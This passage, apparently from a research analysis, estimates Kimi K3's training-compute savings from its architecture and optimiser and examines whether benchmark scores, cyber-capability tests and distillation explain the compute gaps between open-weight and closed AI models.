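The saving in training compute can be estimated from K3's dimensions. Comparing a token with one earlier token takes about 256 FLOP per head, and adding that token's value takes another 256. K3 has 96 heads per layer, and a token has on average half the context before it. With the backward pass included, the total is three times the forward cost:

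attention FLOP per token = 3 × 512 × 96 × (context length / 2) × number of layers

The rest of K3's training takes 6 × 104 billion, or about 6.2e11, FLOP per token. The table shows how many FLOP attention adds if all 93 layers compare tokens directly, and if only 24 do. It leaves out the small, fixed amount of compute that linear attention uses.

| Context length | Added with 93 layers | Added with 24 layers | Saving in total FLOP |
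|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 9% | 2% | 6% |
| 65,536 | 72% | 19% | 31% |
| 262,144 | 288% | 74% | 55% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,152% | 297% | 68% |

According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of the technical report, Moonshot extended K3's context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens during pre-training and from 256,000 to a million in a final stage. Moonshot used only a small share of the training compute on the longest texts, so the saving over the whole run was probably below a third.

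The saving also doesn't change compute ratios based on the 6ND rule, because the rule leaves out the compute used to compare tokens.

These designs matter more when a model is in use. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the FLOP that V3.2 needs to produce a token. DeepSeek measured this in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", so part of the reduction may come from lower precision rather than fewer operations. On short texts V4-Pro probably needs more compute than V3.2, since it uses about a third more parameters for each token. Solar Open 2, a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, also uses linear attention in three of every four layers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the model's memory and computation for a million tokens at about a quarter of what full attention in every layer would need.

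Using less compute on long texts can still raise capability indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many long answers, and a developer with a fixed budget can generate more of them if each takes less compute. This would improve benchmark scores but not pre-training loss (the model's prediction error).

Moonshot even gave up some training efficiency to reduce the compute needed to run K2. *Kimi K2* reports that doubling the number of attention heads reduced the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponent, that is equivalent to roughly 10 to 27 per cent more training compute. But with the extra heads, K2 would have needed much more compute to run on texts of 128,000 tokens, so Moonshot kept 64 heads. K3 has 96, and its linear attention reduces the compute needed to run them.

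### Making better use of the chips

Kimi Delta Attention also illustrates why training time depends on more than the number of FLOP. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its Tensor Cores, which are built for multiplying matrices, but only about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its general-purpose cores. Updating the attention table one token at a time underuses the Tensor Cores, so Moonshot processes tokens in blocks of 16, which produces the same result through matrix multiplications. On a text of a million tokens, this reduces the number of sequential steps from a million to 62,500.

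Moonshot's earlier test model, Kimi Linear, had to do part of this calculation on a slower path. The calculation divides by the cumulative fading over a block, which could get so close to zero that the result was too large for the 16-bit format. In K3, Moonshot limited the fading so that each token leaves at least e^−5, or about 0.7 per cent, of what a row holds. Over 16 tokens, the result can't exceed e^80, or about 5.5e34, which is below the format's limit of 3.4e38. According to Neurohive, the whole calculation can now run on Tensor Cores.

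Gains like this raise utilisation and reduce chip-hours. An analyst who estimates compute from chip-hours and assumes an ordinary utilisation rate will therefore underestimate how many FLOP the model used.

### The Muon optimiser

Some techniques do reduce the number of operations needed. One of the most widely adopted is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns the corrections from the backward pass into changes to the model's weights.

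The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately, according to the size of that weight's recent corrections. Muon works on a whole table of weights at once. The corrections to a table tend to concentrate on a few strong patterns, so a model can learn those quickly and weaker ones slowly. Muon averages recent corrections and then adjusts the result so that all the patterns have about the same strength. Doing this exactly would be slow, but a few rounds of matrix multiplication, typically five, give a good approximation.

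The multiplications add little compute. For a table whose shorter side has length m, five rounds increase training FLOP by a fraction of about 5m / B, where B is the number of tokens the table processes between updates. Moonshot trained K2 in batches of 67 million tokens, so each expert processed about 1.4 million per batch on average. The shorter side of an expert's tables is 2,048, so the five rounds add about 0.7 per cent.

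In February 2025, Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the training FLOP. The experiments used models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. According to a blog post by Timewell, a Japanese company, many people had expected Muon to fail on large models. The post says Moonshot made it work by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights to stop them from growing too large, and by matching the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's.

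Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford found much smaller gains in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They compared ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser's settings separately. Muon and similar optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

Wen and colleagues argue that many studies exaggerate the benefits of new optimisers because they compare them with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one commonly used setup, they made AdamW about twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Moonshot also tuned its AdamW baseline, so poor tuning may not fully explain the disagreement. Model size can't explain much of it either, because the largest models in the two studies were similar in size. Neither study tested models anywhere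 near the size of K2, where the gain could be very small if it keeps shrinking as models grow.

Muon can also make larger runs unstable, because the scores that attention heads use to compare tokens can grow too large. These scores passed 1,000 when Moonshot tried Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters. For K2, the company added QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce a head's scores if the highest score exceeds 100 after an update. *Kimi K2* reports that the model then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

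DeepSeek's high capability per FLOP in the matched pairs can't come from the Muon optimiser. The company trained V3 with AdamW, built R1 and V3.2 on V3, and adopted Muon only for V4. Among the DeepSeek and Moonshot models in those pairs, only Kimi K2.5 benefited from Muon. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as K2.5, so even a twofold gain from Muon would explain only part of that ratio, and none of it if OpenAI used an equally good optimiser.

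### Attention Residuals

In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input. In a model with more than 90 layers, any one layer's contribution can become hard to distinguish from the others.

Attention Residuals, which Moonshot introduced in 2026, give each layer a weighted sum of earlier outputs. The weights come from comparing a learned query with each output. Doing this across all layers would require keeping every layer's output in memory. K3 instead groups its layers into eight blocks of up to 12 and adds up the outputs within each block, so each layer needs to weight only a few block totals.

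In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this block design needed 20 per cent less training compute to match a standard model, a compute multiplier of 1.25, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Raschka puts the design's overhead at about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in use. If the 20 per cent figure excludes this overhead, the net saving in training is about 17 per cent.

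The 20 per cent estimate comes from the company that developed the technique, and the Muon results give reason to expect a smaller gain in independent tests. But DeepSeek also replaced the standard running total in V4, so changing this part of the model probably brings some gain, even if 20 per cent is too high. DeepSeek's design splits the total into several parallel streams and learns how to mix them. Earlier versions of that idea often became unstable in deep models, so DeepSeek requires every row and column of the mixing table to add up to 1, which prevents signals from growing as they pass through the layers.

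### How Moonshot measured a 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3

Neurohive reports that K3's design reached the same loss as K2's with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP, measured on text that Moonshot had kept out of training. Before comparing the two, Moonshot retuned the batch size, learning rate, model shape and number of training tokens per parameter for the new design. Kimi attributes the gain to architecture, training methods and data together.

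The retuning matters because a design can look worse than it is if it is trained with settings chosen for another. Moonshot also searched for the best settings for each option when it compared lowering the learning rate gradually throughout training with lowering it mainly at the end. The gradual version still gave a lower final loss.

The gain is less certain for K3 itself than for the models in the comparison, because the figure for K3 is extrapolated from smaller runs. To measure it directly at full scale, Moonshot would have had to train a model of K2's design with 2.5 times as much compute as K3.

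Separate experiments suggest roughly how much some of the changes contributed. The table assumes that their gains multiply, which may not be true.

| Change from K2 to K3 | Basis for the estimate | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot's experiments with the block version | 1.25 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot's 2025 experiments with Kimi Linear | 1.16 |
| Sparsity raised from 48 to 56 | Trend in Moonshot's K2 experiments | about 1.05 |
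| Everything else | What remains of the 2.5 | about 1.6 |

The last row includes better data, the new learning-rate schedule and a version of Muon that adjusts each attention head separately. Data could account for much of that row, and its effect is particularly hard to interpret. If K3's training data resembled the test text more closely than K2's did, the loss would fall even if the model were no more capable in general.

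If each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes a quarter more compute than the last, a 2.5-fold gain is worth about 4 points. K3 also used 3.2 times as much compute per token as K2, which would be worth another 5 points if both models had trained on the same number of tokens. K3 scored about 17 points higher than K2, so the other 8 or so must come from differences in the amount of training data, post-training and perhaps tuning to the benchmarks.

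Moonshot released K3 a year after K2, so the gain is 2.5-fold a year. That is well below the 6-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores and the 10-fold that Epoch AI guesses when it includes post-training. Moonshot's measurement covers one company and uses pre-training loss, which can't reflect improvements in reinforcement learning.

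## Whether equal benchmark scores mean equal capability

A compute ratio assumes that two models with the same score are equally capable. If the open-weight model's score flatters it more than the closed model's does, the ratio is too high. Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about a quarter more compute, so if the open-weight model's score is g points too high relative to the closed model's,

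corrected ratio = measured ratio / 1.25^g

The ratio of 11 between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would disappear if K2.5's score were about 11 points too high. Eliminating the ratio of 115 between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 would require an error of 21 points, roughly the gap between the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, so inflated scores can't explain all of that ratio.

Kimi K3 is a useful case for judging how large such errors are, because several outside organisations tested it within weeks of its release.

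### Level with Claude Opus 4.8, five months behind the frontier

Moonshot made K3 available on 16 July 2026. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combined nine evaluations. K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

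K3 looked even better in Moonshot's own results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the launch material. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 calculated an unofficial Epoch Capabilities Index score for K3 from the first available results and got only 155.5. That put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

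Epoch AI has since published its own score for K3 of 157.3, with a 90 per cent interval of 154.7 to 159.7. The increase of 1.8 points is equivalent to about 1.5 times the compute, but K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models. The table gives estimates of how far K3 was behind the best American models on its release date. The first four are from scaling01, and the last two follow from Epoch AI's scores and dates.

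| Measure | Compared with | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Models just above and below K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary Epoch score | Models just above and below K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary Epoch score | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's own score | Models just above and below K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's own score | Trend line | 5.1 |

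Epoch AI scores Opus 4.8 at 157.7, only 0.4 points above K3, so it agrees with Artificial Analysis that the two models are about equal. K3 can match Opus 4.8 and still be five months behind the frontier because Opus 4.8 was already behind when Anthropic released it in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored slightly higher in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro had scored four points higher in April.

Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, reached a similar view from using K3. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Ball found it comparable to the best public models of early 2026 in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming task on its own. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but Ball's estimate is close to Epoch AI's trend-line estimate.

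### What a list of benchmarks leaves out

K3's lag is roughly two to four times as long on Epoch AI's index as on the Artificial Analysis index, depending on the method. This is mainly because the two indexes give weight to different abilities. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index uses a wider range of tests and accounts for their difficulty.

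Moonshot's list was also narrow. Of the 35 benchmarks, 12 tested vision, 12 agentic work, 8 coding and 3 knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 points out that none tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or long documents, and none was a serious mathematics benchmark. Kimi's model card has a longer list of 45 benchmarks, which includes one on long documents but still none devoted to cybersecurity or biology. K3 is ahead of Opus 4.8 on 43 of the 45.

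Counting wins also hides the size of the margins. K3 beat Opus 4.8 by 18 points on MCPMark, a test of using software tools, but by only 0.3 on Toolathlon, another tool-use test, and 0.4 on a legal research test. All three count equally towards the 43, even though rerunning the tests might reverse the two small wins.

Besides choosing which results to publish, a developer can improve its model's standing by creating practice tasks that resemble a public benchmark, rewarding the model for solving them during reinforcement learning, and keeping the version that scores best. Developers call this hill-climbing. It doesn't require the benchmark's actual questions. The model gains real skill, but its score overstates how well it does on kinds of tasks it didn't practise. Agentic and coding tasks are particularly suited to hill-climbing because a program can often check whether the model succeeded.

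The closed models' safeguards lowered some of their scores in Moonshot's comparison. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request to Fable 5, the service could fall back to another model. This happened on 35 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, where K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks. The comparison is fair as a test of the service, because a customer would get the same refusals, but it favours K3 as a test of what each company's training achieved.

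Moonshot also tested K3 with its own Kimi Code software on many coding benchmarks, and used other software for most rivals. The choice of software seems to have made little difference. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with the official leaderboard's software.

### Longer answers raise scores without more training

A reasoning model usually does better if it can write more before it answers. Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum effort setting for every result in the model card, and Ball found the model "very token hungry". Kimi K3 scores 17 on the Artificial Analysis index at its low setting. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* reports that the model scored 44 at maximum effort on a revised version of the index and wrote 160 million tokens during the tests. If the score of 17 also comes from the revised version, the effort setting alone accounts for the 27-point difference.

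This extra work doesn't appear in the training compute. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so the 132 million tokens that K3 wrote for the original index took

2 × 104 billion × 132 million ≈ 2.7e19 FLOP

which is less than a three-hundred-thousandth of 1e25 FLOP, a plausible lower figure for K3's training. A developer can therefore raise a model's score, and its apparent capability per training FLOP, by letting it write longer answers.

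Maximum effort alone can't explain K3's results against closed models, because Moonshot generally tested those models at their highest settings too. The more relevant comparison is the cost of reaching each score. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on the original index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. K3 matched Opus 4.8's score at about half the cost, while Sol scored higher than K3 for slightly more.

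Kimi K3 loses that advantage on longer tasks. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, models produce spreadsheets and other office documents from thousands of files. K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Prices include profit margins, so none of these figures shows which model used less compute per answer.

Ideally, analysts would compare the training compute of models that reach the same score using the same compute per answer. They can't do this for closed models without knowing how many parameters those models use for each token. A rough alternative is to compare scores at equal cost, or at several effort settings.

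Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, illustrates a related problem. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes it as K3 with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. It scored 55 on a recent version of the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to score 55, while the median for comparable models was 87 million (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

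K3.1 Pro and K3 come from the same pre-training run, but K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher, if the versions of the index are comparable. The 6ND rule gives the same pre-training compute for both, so an analyst who used only that figure would credit Moonshot with a large efficiency gain. Some of the improvement in score came from additional reinforcement learning compute, which Moonshot has not quantified. Epoch AI's September scores predate K3.1 Pro, so they can't show whether it improved as much on a broader set of tests.

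### Private tests and outside rankings

A developer can't train on a private benchmark's questions because the organisation running it never publishes them. If K3's high scores came mainly from preparing for public tests, it should do worse on private ones.

AA-Briefcase is fully private, and K3 did very well on it. It scored 1543, second only to Fable 5's 1574. These are Elo ratings, which the usual formula converts into the chance that one competitor beats another:

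chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

By this formula, Fable 5's work would be better than K3's about 54 per cent of the time. The model card lists 1548 for K3 and 1354 for Opus 4.8, a closed model that matches K3 on Epoch AI's index. Those scores would give K3 a 75 per cent chance of beating Opus 4.8, so K3 did better on this private test than its overall score would suggest. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on similar office work, since keeping the questions secret doesn't hide the type of task.

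K3 also ranked highly in other tests that Moonshot didn't run. Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. It put K3 above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and above Opus 4.8 in its general text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 also came second on an index run by the testing company Vals AI, according to the newsletter Interconnects. In the newsletter's view, K3 cut the gap between open and closed models from six to nine months, an estimate that is debated, to perhaps three to five.

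Together, these results make it unlikely that K3 scored well mainly because of which benchmarks Moonshot selected. They don't rule out that Moonshot targeted coding and office work specifically, because most of them measure those abilities, which Moonshot's own list also emphasised.

### Government tests of hacking ability

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested an ability that was largely missing from that list. CAISI had already evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance and cost. That November, it found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

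In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated K3 using two main tests.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

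The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes gave K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Most cyber-capable American models |
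|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, but clearly worse than the strongest American models. Refusals don't explain that difference, because K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks and the institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards.

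The results alone don't show that K3 is weaker than closed models with the same general score, because the institutes compared it with the closed models that are best at hacking, which probably also score higher on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5, the highest-scoring model on the index when K3 came out, was 5.2 points ahead. On a benchmark with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, a gap of that size should lower a success rate of 20 in 41 to about 10 in 41, but K3 had no successes.

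This rough calculation suggests that K3 is weaker at writing exploits than its general score implies. Heavy training on security tasks would also raise a model's hacking scores without changing its general score much.

The assessment has other limits. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models use more tasks. ExploitBench is also public, so any developer could have prepared for it. The simulated network had no defenders, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty.

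Hacking scores may become harder to interpret for later models. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. A low hacking score for that model could reflect this decision rather than how much capability Moonshot got from its training compute.

### Epoch AI's four-month average

K3 is one model, and its lag could be unusual. Epoch AI estimated the average lag between the best open-weight and closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

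1. It takes the open-weight model with the highest index score available on that day.
2. It compares that model with each closed model that was the best in the world when it came out, using many refits of the index on resampled benchmark results.
3. It counts the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits.
4. It finds the most recent date on which the open-weight model could still plausibly match the best closed one, and counts the days since then.

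Open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months. The test for catching up is lenient because an open-weight model can pass while scoring lower than the closed model in 95 per cent of the refits, so uncertainty in the scores shortens the measured lag. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The gap in points fits the longer figure better. The best closed model was 8 points ahead on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

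K3 then cut the gap between the best open-weight model and Fable 5 from 10.5 to 5.2 points. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 152.0.

Epoch AI says its average gap may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones. This is plausibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for public benchmarks. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the size of this effect. If it inflated open-weight scores by 3 points relative to closed ones, the real gap would be 11 points instead of 8, and the extra 3 points are equivalent to another two and a half months. It would also halve every compute ratio between a closed and an open-weight model.

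The other reason is that closed developers don't always release their best models, and Epoch AI can only score models that enough people have tested. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but, according to scaling01, its employees had been using a version since 24 February, six weeks earlier. Such delays make the lag between companies longer than the lag between their released models. They don't affect compute ratios, which compare only released models with similar scores.

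Closed developers also train for benchmarks. They publish long tables of results at launch and have the same reasons as Moonshot to do well on popular tests. If both sides inflate their scores equally, the compute ratio stays the same, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models' scores tend to drop on private tests, yet K3 came second on AA-Briefcase. An individual model's score could plausibly be off by a few points, which would change its compute ratio by a factor of two or three.

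### Kimi K3's training compute

K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so the 6ND rule gives

6 × 104 billion × tokens ≈ 6.2e11 FLOP × tokens

NVIDIA lists the number of training tokens for K3 as undisclosed. K3's pre-training would have passed 1e25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for K2 in 2025, and Epoch AI's compute figure for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion in total.

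| Training tokens | Same as | Estimated training FLOP for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Kimi K2 | 9.7e24 |
| 30 trillion | Kimi K2.5 (implied) | 1.9e25 |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1e25 |
| 50 trillion | Hypothetical | 3.1e25 |

Moonshot is unlikely to have trained a much larger model on less text than K2.5, so a reasonable guess for the larger model's training compute is about 2e25 FLOP, excluding reinforcement learning. That is three to four times the estimate for K2.5 and nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

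The figures for K3's closed rivals are much less reliable. scaling01 collected several guesses at their total parameter counts. The head of the coding company Cursor said that Opus and GPT models, which scaling01 takes to mean Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, were similar in size to Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. Other guesses are about 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion.

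Training compute depends on active parameters, and none of these guesses covers those. The next table shows what the guesses would imply about training compute if each model used 4 per cent of its parameters per token, about the same share as K3, or 25 per cent. It assumes that every model, including K3, was trained on 30 trillion tokens.

| Closed model | Guessed total parameters | FLOP at 4% active | FLOP at 25% active | Compared with K3 |
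|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 trillion | 1.1e25 | 6.8e25 | 0.6 to 3.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 trillion | 2.2e25 | 1.4e26 | 1.2 to 7.2 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 trillion | 7.2e25 | 4.5e26 | 3.8 to 24 times |

The guessed sizes differ by a factor of 7, and the implied compute differs by a factor of about 40. Different token counts would widen the range.

Only Opus 4.8 has nearly the same index score as K3. The ratio of its training compute to K3's could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6, even if the guess at its size is right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7 points higher than K3, and correcting for that difference gives a ratio of 0.5 to 3.1. On these guesses, Moonshot may have used several times less compute than Anthropic and OpenAI for the same capability, or it may have used more.

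Commentators nevertheless treated K3 as evidence that Moonshot had overcome a large shortage of compute. The Decoder quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who credited a talented small team with making up for much of the deficit. Moonshot probably has far less total compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could have spent a larger share of its compute on K3. Its smaller total therefore doesn't show that K3 took less compute to train than Opus 4.8.

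## Copying, training on rivals' outputs and the cost of going first

An open-weight developer might match a closed model with less compute because it has better methods, or because it came second and could use ideas, or even text, that another company had already paid to produce. Coming second mostly helps a developer catch up, whereas better methods could also put it ahead.

Anson Ho tried to separate these explanations in an April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI. Ho starts with companies' total compute rather than the compute used to train single models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho asks whether companies like these two could make up a tenfold gap by innovating faster, copying ideas or training on the leaders' outputs.

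### A method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged

Ho's criterion is that a technique narrows a compute gap only if it helps the poorer company more. In terms of effective compute,

effective gap = (richer company's FLOP × its multiplier) / (poorer company's FLOP × its multiplier)

Suppose the richer company has ten times the compute. If both companies adopt a method with a multiplier of 3, the multipliers cancel and the gap is still tenfold. If only the poorer company has the method, the gap falls to 3.3 times. If the method works better at large scale, so that the richer company gets a multiplier of 4 and the poorer one gets 2, the gap grows to 20 times.

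The same reasoning applies to the matched pairs. A method that helped OpenAI and Moonshot equally can't explain any of the 11-fold ratio between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

### Inventing faster than the leaders

A company short of compute has good reason to try risky methods that might use less of it. DeepSeek developed latent attention and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A company with much larger training runs loses more if an untested method fails, so it may prefer familiar ones.

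Ho still thinks the richer companies probably invent faster. They can run more experiments, including the large ones that show whether a compute saving lasts as models grow. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute in larger runs. Higher pay may help too. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, still about a twofold difference after adjusting for purchasing power.

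Ho also points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But a few famous breakthroughs are weak evidence of who makes the many smaller improvements, and Ho concedes that the breakthroughs may not have required much compute. The evidence gives no strong reason to expect poorer companies to invent faster, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek or Moonshot did so for a year or two.

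### Copying ideas

Ideas spread when researchers talk or change jobs, and when outsiders reconstruct a method from what its inventors have disclosed. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to work out how to do it.

Ho's clearest example involves AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

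Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4e21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2's 3e21. RoseTTAFold's developers used 64 V100 chips for four weeks, so at Ho's assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, the estimate implies a peak of about 30 trillion operations per second per chip. Epoch AI used a peak of 125 trillion for the same kind of chip when it estimated the compute for iGPT-L. With that peak and the same utilisation, RoseTTAFold would have taken 5.8e21 FLOP, about twice as much as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold therefore shows that outsiders can copy quickly, but not that copying saves training compute.

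Reasoning models spread just as fast. Several companies released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, and some used several times less compute. Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic, a well-funded company, reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, which would be faster than any poorly funded company is known to have copied a rival.

Copying does badly on Ho's criterion because rich companies can copy too, and open-weight models are the easiest to learn from. A follower also needs time to work out what the leader did and then train a new model, which takes perhaps three months, while the leader keeps improving.

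### Training on a stronger model's answers

Ho finds distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. In strict distillation, a small "student" model learns from the full set of probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. These probabilities show how plausible the alternatives to the chosen token were, which ordinary text doesn't. Companies now use the word more loosely to mean training on a teacher's written answers, the easiest thing for an outsider to collect from a rival's service.

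DeepSeek tested distillation with its R1 model as the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. The scores below are from Epoch AI. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The compute figures for the students assume that Alibaba trained them on as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training FLOP | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
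|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | about 3.3e24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 3.5e24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 1.5e24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 7.6e23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 1.6e23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training itself took very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32B model takes about 7.7e20 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the compute used to pre-train it. Ho classes this as strict distillation, although training on 800,000 examples sounds more like the looser kind.

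Distillation saves far more compute on some tests than on others. Ho estimates that it cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that worked answers can teach a model how to approach a problem, but a few billion tokens can't supply all the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires. Three of the four student models also scored above 92 per cent on MATH, so the test was becoming too easy to show differences between models.

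The experiment doesn't show that a company can match a teacher model with less compute. The 32B student used about as much pre-training compute as R1 but scored 9 points lower on GPQA. The smaller students used much less compute but fell further behind.

Evidence from wider sets of benchmarks is thin. Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. That is a sixfold saving in FLOP for models of equal size under the 6ND rule. But distillation was only one part of Ai2's method, so Ho treats six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Another hint comes from OpenAI's smaller models. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5 probably has several times as many parameters. The mini model does worse on some other tests,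 particularly those that require a lot of knowledge.

Ho concludes that distillation can probably reduce the training compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Very small student models can't learn everything a teacher model can do, and companies can keep their strongest models private. A student also still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many kinds of task.

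A several-fold saving from distillation would be enough to explain the more moderate compute ratios. After correcting for release dates at 6-fold a year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 each took about 5 times as much compute as the open-weight models matched with them. If DeepSeek and Moonshot trained heavily on closed models' outputs, distillation could account for all of that difference, but it couldn't account for ratios of 100.

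### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House allege

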